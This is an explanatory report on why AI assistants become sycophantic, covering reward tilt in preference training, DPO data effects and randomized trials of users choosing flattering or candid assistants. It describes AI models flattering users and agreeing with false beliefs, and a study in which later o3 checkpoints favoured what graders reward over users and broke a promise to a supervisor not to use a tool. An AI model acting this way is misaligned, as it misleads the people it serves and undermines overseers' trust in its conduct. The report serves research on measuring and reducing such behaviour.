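The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger values of exp(t × r). In the example with t = 10, exp(t × r) is 7.44 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones, if the reward for a correction is set to zero. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 6.44 = 1.61. Dividing it by Z, which is 4.22, gives a rise of 38 percentage points in the share of agreeing answers, from 50% to 88%.

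Under weak optimization, only average rewards matter. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, a difference called the reward tilt. The reward tilt is easy to measure, but it can give the wrong direction of change under stronger optimization, because a few very high-scoring answers come to outweigh the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that every agreeing answer earns 1, while one in twenty correcting answers earns 3 and the others earn 0. The reward tilt is 0.85 in favour of agreement, and agreement rises from 50% to 58% at a tilt strength of 1. At a tilt strength of 2, it falls to 26% because the high-scoring corrections now outweigh all the other answers. A developer should therefore look at the highest scores in each group as well as the averages.

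### From raters' choices to the reward

The reward tilt is estimated from pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough raters, the average log-odds across pairs equals the reward tilt. If the choices fit the model only roughly, the average still has the right sign as long as it is large compared with the reward model's errors.

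Average log-odds can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the reward tilt is about −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. A developer who counted only wins would expect weak optimization to increase agreement, but it would reduce it.

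This bias favours whichever side the user is on. It can be positive both for a user who supports a policy and for one who opposes it, so balancing a dataset politically does not remove it.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, since that person certainly holds the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the messages produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters, but they have not tested this. A direct test would be to show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the messages and to strangers, then compare their choices. The result would matter a good deal for companies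 that train on thumbs-up ratings, because users give those ratings to answers in their own chats.

### Scoring agreeing and correcting answers

In their own test, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is ...") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, and subtracted the average score of the correcting answers from that of the agreeing ones.

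The reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts, but it favoured agreement on roughly 30–40%, slightly more often when the user challenged an answer. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which applies a reward without any training, to check whether the tilt predicts behaviour. A model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt.

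This confirmation is limited because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. It does show that scores for answers written to instructions carry over to answers that another model writes without them. There is less evidence from actual training. One model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised checkpoint it started from.

The instructions also changed more than whether the answer agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user may sound more encouraging or confident, and the reward model may score that tone higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no clear error. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and a reward model that prefers "blue" seems to do little harm. A developer repeating the test should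 use clear mistakes, match each pair of answers for length and warmth, and score them with the reward model used in training, since the public ones have at most about 7 billion parameters and commercial ones are often much larger.

### Why the average may hardly move

A reward can favour agreement on a third of prompts without raising average agreement, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If agreement rises by 13 points on 35% of prompts and falls by 7 points on the rest, the average stays the same. Such a reward is therefore consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

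The reward's effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users. With a lead of 0.20 and a tilt strength of 5, a model that agrees half the time gains 23 percentage points, while models that agree 2% or 95% of the time gain only about 3. Several of the models that Yang and colleagues tested already matched users' opinions in 80–92% of answers after SFT, so the reward could add little.

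A flat average could also mean that the reward has no effect on agreement. To tell the difference, the developer can group the prompts by reward tilt and compare the checkpoints within each group. If the reward affects agreement, agreement should have risen on prompts with a positive tilt and fallen on those with a negative tilt.

Changing the reward is another way to test whether it favours the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is a penalty on answers that endorse them. In the two-answer example the penalty is 0.20, equal to the lead that raters gave to agreement. They did not train a model with it, but *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports on a similar penalty. Models rated the same text on a five-point scale after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy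 reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for kinds of text left out of training.

If a penalty reduces sycophancy, that does not prove the original reward caused it, because the penalty could also suppress a habit the model learned from its example answers. To test the original reward, the developer should train two copies of the same supervised checkpoint, one with that reward and one with the reward's bias towards sycophancy removed. The difference in sycophancy between the copies is the bias's contribution.

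### What preference data contain

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied human comparisons of answers and the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. All else being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. When the researchers optimized answers against the reward model, two kinds of sycophancy increased: adjusting feedback to the user's stated opinion of a text, and repeating mistakes from the user's message.

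Later analyses found the same direction but small differences. Cheng and colleagues applied their ELEPHANT judges to pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Validation of the user appeared in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected answers. Preferred answers were also slightly more likely to be indirect (58% against 54%), but no more likely to accept the user's framing. If models accept users' framing as often as the ELEPHANT benchmark suggests, these preferences do not explain why.

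For the three public collections described earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues accounted for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table excludes ties.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
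|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The invented figure of 55% is therefore realistic. But these percentages include users who were right, and in many cases the preferred answer agreed with the user when agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

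The collections differ most where agreeing with the user is a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge answers to their own messages, so the conjecture about shared mistakes would predict a high margin there, but the collections differ in too many other ways for this to test it. The contrast does show that "human preference" is too broad to name as a cause, since one group of people rewarded misplaced agreement and another slightly penalized it.

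Reading the data can also fail to reveal that it favours a behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues traced Olmo 3's increase in sycophancy to its preference stage. They had a language model look for agreement in all the preference pairs. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the premise, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true, but only 10.6% of the time if it was false. Anyone inspecting these pairs would conclude that they teach a model to agree only when the premise is true.

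Yet the model became more sycophantic. If the preferred answers in DPO always come from one model and the rejected answers from another, the implied reward that best explains the labels is one for resembling the first model rather than the second. In half of Olmo 3's pairs, the first model gave way to challenges more often than the second, so this reward favoured giving way. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples made no difference.

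For this reason, a developer should use the reward itself to score answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them, even if the data look clean. With DPO, an answer's implied reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it, so the developer can use the checkpoints from before and after DPO to calculate how much the reward favours one kind of answer over the other.

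### When raters disagree

Even an accurate summary of raters' choices can misrepresent what is good for them. Suppose that, for 80% of café owners, praise for a weak plan is worth 1 point more than candour because it cheers them up. The other 20% are about to sign a lease, and for them praise is worth 10 points less than candour. On average, praise is worse by 1.2 points. If every owner chooses the answer that is better for them, praise is chosen in 80% of comparisons, and its reward is higher than candour's by ln 4, or about 1.4.

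*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the same problem with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices leads the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but harms poorer students a lot. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by how often they beat other answers on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count, which ignores how much each person cares. It also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling is fairly harmless when people disagree about every answer to the same degree, but opinions about praise probably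 vary more than opinions about spelling.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness ratings, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness ratings and 53% when it was trained on both. A low figure therefore suggests that raters are applying different standards. A developer could check for one in ratings of responses to requests for feedback, where some raters may want encouragement and others criticism.

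Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be when users also choose inconsistently. They argue that standard methods train models for a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. They measure the loss by comparing the highest average benefit a model could provide with the benefit it provides after training. The loss depends on how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If they choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, even the best possible method may deliver only about 40% of the achievable benefit. RLHF and DPO can do far worse, especially when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The researchers constructed these worst cases to prove a limit, so they do not indicate how much real users lose.

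A positive reward tilt is no substitute for C, the share of occasions on which users would choose the behaviour, because it can reflect a weak preference in a large group. Developers who record which rater made each choice can at least fit the reward separately for different groups of raters and check whether the tilt changes sign between them.

### Rewarding warmth and getting agreement

A reward can increase agreement without paying for it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cold one, and the starting model's answers are distributed as follows (all figures invented):

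| | Agrees | Corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Warm (reward 1) | 40% | 10% |
| Cold (reward 0) | 10% | 40% |

Training at a tilt strength of 1 raises the model's agreement rate from 50% to 64%, because most of its warm answers happen to agree. The covariance rule predicts this increase, since it depends on which answers score well, not why.

The two measurements of how far the reward favours agreement now give different results. Among the model's own answers, those that agree with the user score 0.6 points higher on average (0.8 against 0.2). On pairs matched for warmth, the difference is zero. The developer needs both figures, because the model's own answers predict what training will do and the matched pairs show what is being rewarded. The remedy here would be to teach the model to correct people warmly, for instance with better example answers. Cutting the reward for warmth would also reduce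 agreement, but it would take away something users may value.

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported experimental evidence in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note. A developer who asked only for a friendlier tone could get both effects even if no rater preferred a wrong answer.

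Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own experiment shows how this can happen when an AI judge provides the reward. They picked 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for each quality, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded answers that "validate [the user's] views", and the social harmony instructions rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

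The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with these instructions and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers on average, compared with 36.9% for the other copies. The gap grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3 at step 1,000. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

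The three-point effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the qualities to produce an effect. With 20 qualities picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. A copy trained with neutral instructions also agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of answers, so most of the behaviour had some other source. The experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is important in commercial assistants.

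### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Such a model would flatter users when it predicted that graders would reward flattery, regardless of what it predicted users would prefer. Its answers alone would not reveal this strategy as long as graders reward what users prefer, because a model that follows users' preferences would give the same answers.

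Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated user preference from training pressure by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which graders prefer one style of computer code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not have worked, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

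The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its wishes conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead set users against the leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's reported wishes.

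Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader valued finished tasks and the leadership valued honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

Nobody in these experiments asked for reassurance or praise, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They suggest that a model might attend to graders in coding tasks and rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat. The method could be adapted to flattery fairly easily. A developer could teach one copy of the café assistant that graders reward praise while users want candour, teach another copy the reverse, and give both the same weak business plans.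 If the copy taught that graders reward praise gave more of it, users' preferences would explain little of the assistant's behaviour.

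## Letting users choose under random assignment

Testing the reward doesn't provide C, the share of occasions on which users would choose flattery. The most direct way to estimate C is to let people choose between answers with and without flattery, which measures their immediate preference.

### How a blind choice trial works

Suppose the café assistant's developer wants to know how many owners would pick praise. The developer writes three sets of hidden instructions for the same model, telling it to affirm the user's views, stay impartial or question them. All versions get the same instructions on tone, length and formatting. Each owner discusses their own plan with every version, under names such as Model A and Model B, and picks one to continue with. A computer shuffles the names and the order for each owner, so a habit of favouring the first assistant doesn't look like a preference for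 one style. The developer asks for reasons only after the choice, because asking earlier would tell owners what to look for.

It is important that the chatbots being compared run on the same underlying model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, in most cases after a few minutes with a chatbot. They randomly assigned both the chatbot's model, GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, and whether its instructions made it ordinary or more sycophantic. Participants then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that a few of these choices would count. The newer model raised the share who kept their chatbot by 5.6 percentage points, while extra sycophancy lowered it by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. If a trial had compared a sycophantic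 GPT-4o with an ordinary GPT-5.2, its result would mostly have reflected the change of model.

Tone is harder to keep equal, because agreement tends to sound warm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. A trial can separate the two by varying agreement and tone independently, so that some people get warm disagreement and others get cool agreement.

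### Affirmation compared with disapproval

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues included this kind of comparison in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because the human rate in one comparison was zero. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models about 48 points more often. On Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

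Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the first two, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or took the community's view. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. Participants then rated how right they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies.

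| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or machine-like tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use. Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the assistant 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Warmth alone does not explain these differences. The first experiment varied tone separately from content, and a friendlier tone had no detectable effect on participants' quality ratings, intention to return or view of the conflict.

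These experiments compared an affirming assistant with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng's team had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer affirmation to disapproval, but they may not prefer it to impartial advice. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so those who said they would return were not choosing between two assistants.

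### Choosing among three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added an impartial assistant and a real choice. They first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. Participants rated emotional support, meaning understanding and care, as 0.77 standard deviations more important from someone close to them than from an AI system. For validation and recognition of their strengths, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations. They rated practical advice as about equally important from both.

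In a second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (0.73), but not detectably higher for practical advice. It was therefore better at the kind of support people mainly look for from those close to them.

Another 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o for three turns each, then chose one. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference. People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave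 the most objective advice.

The studies asked different questions, so their results don't show that people say one thing and choose another. The first compared AI with friends and family, while the last offered only AI. Someone may prefer to be comforted by a sister and still want an assistant to be kind when the sister is asleep. Still, the developer should not use people's stated priorities to estimate C, since few readers of the first study would have predicted the 54.6%.

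The neutral version may also have been at a disadvantage. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, but Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral replies. If this made the replies stilted or cold, some participants may have rejected them for their style rather than their impartiality.

### The other 45%

The remaining 227 people chose one of the other two assistants, and the paper's test statistic implies that they split 125 to 102. A developer who has to pick one default would match the most first choices with the sycophantic version, but 45% of people would get a style they had just turned down. An assistant that is sycophantic with everyone therefore has an excess, as defined earlier, of about 45 percentage points, even though a majority chose sycophancy. Strong optimization on pooled choices pushes a model towards being sycophantic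 with everyone.

The evidence so far offers the developer little help in predicting who wants candour. In the *Science* experiments, demographics, personality and attitudes to AI did not detectably change how much more people trusted or liked sycophantic replies. In Ibrahim's second study, frequent and infrequent users of AI rated the assistants' support similarly. A menu of styles would let people choose for themselves, but it would also let a majority choose the sycophantic one.

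A single choice doesn't establish that the 45% are a distinct group. Perhaps 55% of people always want affirmation, or perhaps everybody wants it 55% of the time. The developer can find out by repeating the trial with the same people and a new problem. In the first case, 55% would choose the sycophantic version both times, while in the second only about 30% would (0.55 × 0.55). A permanent setting would suit people with stable tastes, but if tastes vary from day to day, the assistant needs to ask what kind of help the person wants each time.

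### Alternatives and topics

The result also depends on which alternatives users have. If Ibrahim's team had offered only two assistants, the sycophantic one's share could have been anywhere from 55% to 80%, depending on which alternative they left out and which of the remaining two its users chose instead.

Making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic doesn't seem to improve users' ratings of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher on respect, satisfaction or trust than the version without special instructions. The objective version scored lower than the version without special instructions on all three.

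Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be close to the level of validation users like best. That is possible, but they did not test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one. If users' favourite level were well below the current one, extra sycophancy would also lower the ratings. A developer should test at least three levels, with the current assistant in the middle and the same tone throughout.

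The topic may matter too. Ibrahim's participants brought personal problems, for which feeling understood is part of the help. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants often had money at stake, and they were keener to consult a chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. The two trials differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the topic. The developer could isolate it by having the same people choose an assistant once for a quarrel with a business partner and once for a cash-flow forecast.

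Agreement can also reduce trust if it looks insincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. With compliments, the agreeing assistant seemed less authentic than the balanced one (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), and this was associated with lower trust. One participant compared the flattering version to a "yes man". Without compliments, the agreeing assistant seemed more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 against 3.71).

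Users may therefore find agreement harder to discount when it comes without praise, and a developer who removes only the compliments could make the remaining agreement more convincing. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect was small and participants rated the complimentary assistants as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

### Short conversations and unnoticed errors

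After three turns, users can notice an assistant's manner but have had little time to see whether its candid advice helps. Three turns are also far too few to study emotional escalation. After thirty, users might have tired of the praise or grown attached to it. The developer can test this by randomly assigning some people to choose after three turns and others after thirty.

Users may also like a sycophantic answer because they don't know it is wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot went along with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students achieved, on average, 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one.

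Despite this gap, the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some blamed their own prompts for the poor answers. With so few students, Bo and colleagues could have missed a modest difference in ratings. The students did sense that they had made more progress with the corrective chatbot, but the helpfulness ratings alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer it.

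People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But students busy with a faulty program have less attention to spare, and Bo's two chatbots differed in whether they agreed with misconceptions, not in how effusive they were.

A choice trial can measure how much of the demand depends on such mistakes. Before the café owners choose, the developer could show a random half of them a count of the people who walk down the street. Suppose 55% of the uninformed owners choose the flattering assistant, but 30% of the informed ones do. Then 25 percentage points of the apparent demand came from owners who would not have chosen it if they had seen the count, and the other 30 came from owners who wanted encouragement anyway.

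### From a choice to a want

The 54.6% is good evidence that many people want affirmation when they ask for personal advice, so users probably wouldn't want all affirming behaviour removed. It doesn't explain how a commercial assistant came to behave this way, because the researchers used instructions to produce the styles.

The participants may also have acquired their taste for agreeable assistants from ones they already used. A blind trial hides the assistant's name but doesn't undo years of exposure, so only a trial with people new to assistants can test for that.

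People also choose before they have lived with the consequences, so their choice is not a considered preference. In the *Science* study, 75% of the people who received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones. Participants did not know about this difference when they said whether they would return to the assistant, and an unrepaired quarrel had not yet had time to harm them. Ibrahim's team also followed a separate group for three weeks, which gave some of the consequences time to appear.

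## Following users' preferences over weeks of exposure

A café owner who picks the flattering assistant after three turns may be tired of it by the end of the month, in which case the early choice overstated how much the owner wants flattery. An owner who was indifferent at first may instead come to rely on the praise. A trial lasting several weeks can detect both changes if it assigns users to versions at random.

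Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can go on wanting something that pleases them less and less. A thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, and a return visit to a measure of wanting. If users come to like an assistant less but still want it as much, its ratings will fall while its usage does not.

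### Five doses of relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with relationship-seeking. They trained a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations that they could add or subtract while the model wrote. Adding it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made the model more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five doses from −1 to +1, where 0 is the unmodified model.

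Users find a steering vector harder to override than a written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, relationship-seeking scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale in models that had only written instructions, and by less than a quarter of a point in strongly steered models.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

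After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points. About half of this change came from ratings of the relationship-seeking versions, which fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19. A developer who trains on preferences from first conversations will therefore overestimate how much more engaging people will find a relationship-seeking assistant later. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ detectably between the two kinds of assistant.

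Wanting followed a different course. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose in every condition, by about 2 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid daily task. The loss of pay may explain part of the general rise, but not the difference between doses, since everyone's pay ended. Participants' sense that the model understood them declined over the same period, also faster at higher doses.

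The best evidence that using an AI can create a want comes from people's predictions of their own behaviour. After four weeks, people who had used a relationship-seeking version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people who had used a relationship-avoiding version, adjusting for their answers before the trial. The versions were randomly assigned, so the difference is an effect of the version.

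It is still only an intention, and a behavioural test gave a less clear result. When participants learned that the researchers would shut the model down, 44% gave up some of their time to say goodbye to it. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were not detectably more likely to do so, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month:

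| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who came to want the model more while liking it less include people from every condition, even those who talked to the coldest version. This figure therefore isn't the effect of relationship-seeking. To express that effect, the researchers used the "number needed to harm", which epidemiologists use to describe risks:

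number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The number needed to harm also happened to be 23, meaning that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking version and 21% with a relationship-avoiding one. So most people who showed it with a relationship-seeking version would probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one too. When the researchers compared people who had both a relationship-seeking model and personal topics with people who had neither, the number needed to harm was 11, a difference of about 9 points.

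"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it doesn't distinguish someone whose liking fell slightly from someone who was becoming dependent. Because separation distress rose on average in every condition, the extra cases may result more from falling liking than from growing desire. Relationship-seeking also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the four weeks.

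### What the doses imply about overshooting

People found the model most engaging at a dose of 0.5 and less engaging at 1. Attachment and interest in future AI companionship also peaked at 0.5. To see where existing assistants stood, Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.39.

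This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that training overshoots, that developers have made assistants more relationship-seeking than people enjoy. The typical 2025 model was below the dose people liked best, judged by immediate preference. Individual models may still have exceeded that dose, and the typical model may have exceeded it since. Scores were rising by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and one unit of dose added about 2.4 points in the researchers' validation tests. At that rate, the median would pass 0.5 in well under a year. This estimate is rough because the two figures came from different AI graders, so a developer should score its current model rather than rely on the 2025 median.

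The best-liked dose of relationship-seeking is also a doubtful target. It may fall as people get used to the assistant, since the advantage of relationship-seeking shrank over the month. People also became most attached at that dose. If users would rather not become attached to an assistant, on reflection they could prefer a dose well below 0.5, and the 2025 median might then be too high.

When the researchers raised the dose from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than they used in the trials, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants were therefore rating a mixture of warmth, self-disclosure and agreement. The peak applies to that mixture rather than to flattery or agreement alone, and the amount participants liked best may be different for each trait.

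### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues varied the assistant's agreement with users rather than its relationship-seeking. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26). These effects are small, but they suggest that an assistant can become more attractive without improving, if it makes talking to other people seem like more work.

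In the three-week study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it four times a week about possibly unwise choices they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support on them could do real harm, so the results may overstate the effect in everyday use.

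People remained somewhat more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to the assistant. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference between the assistants appeared early in the study and persisted. This looks more like a preference that forms quickly and lasts than a craving that builds over weeks.

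Users of the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their social lives by the end (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is tentative because the study randomised which assistant people used, but not how understood they felt.

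The sycophantic and neutral assistants differed detectably on only one of the study's four main outcomes, people's inclination to seek advice. The researchers found no clear effect on how understood people felt by others, on their intellectual humility or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The result on social satisfaction was exploratory, so it needs replication more than the result on seeking advice.

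### When feeling understood rises or falls

The two long trials seem to conflict. Over three weeks with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, people felt increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. Over four weeks with the steered models, people felt less and less understood, especially at higher doses.

The main reason may be that the behaviours differ. An assistant that affirms what someone says has something new to affirm with each new problem, whereas a model's claims to have feelings and experiences may become less convincing with repetition. The conversations also differed. Half of the people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues discussed government policy with a model that argued for one side, which gave it little opportunity to understand them personally.

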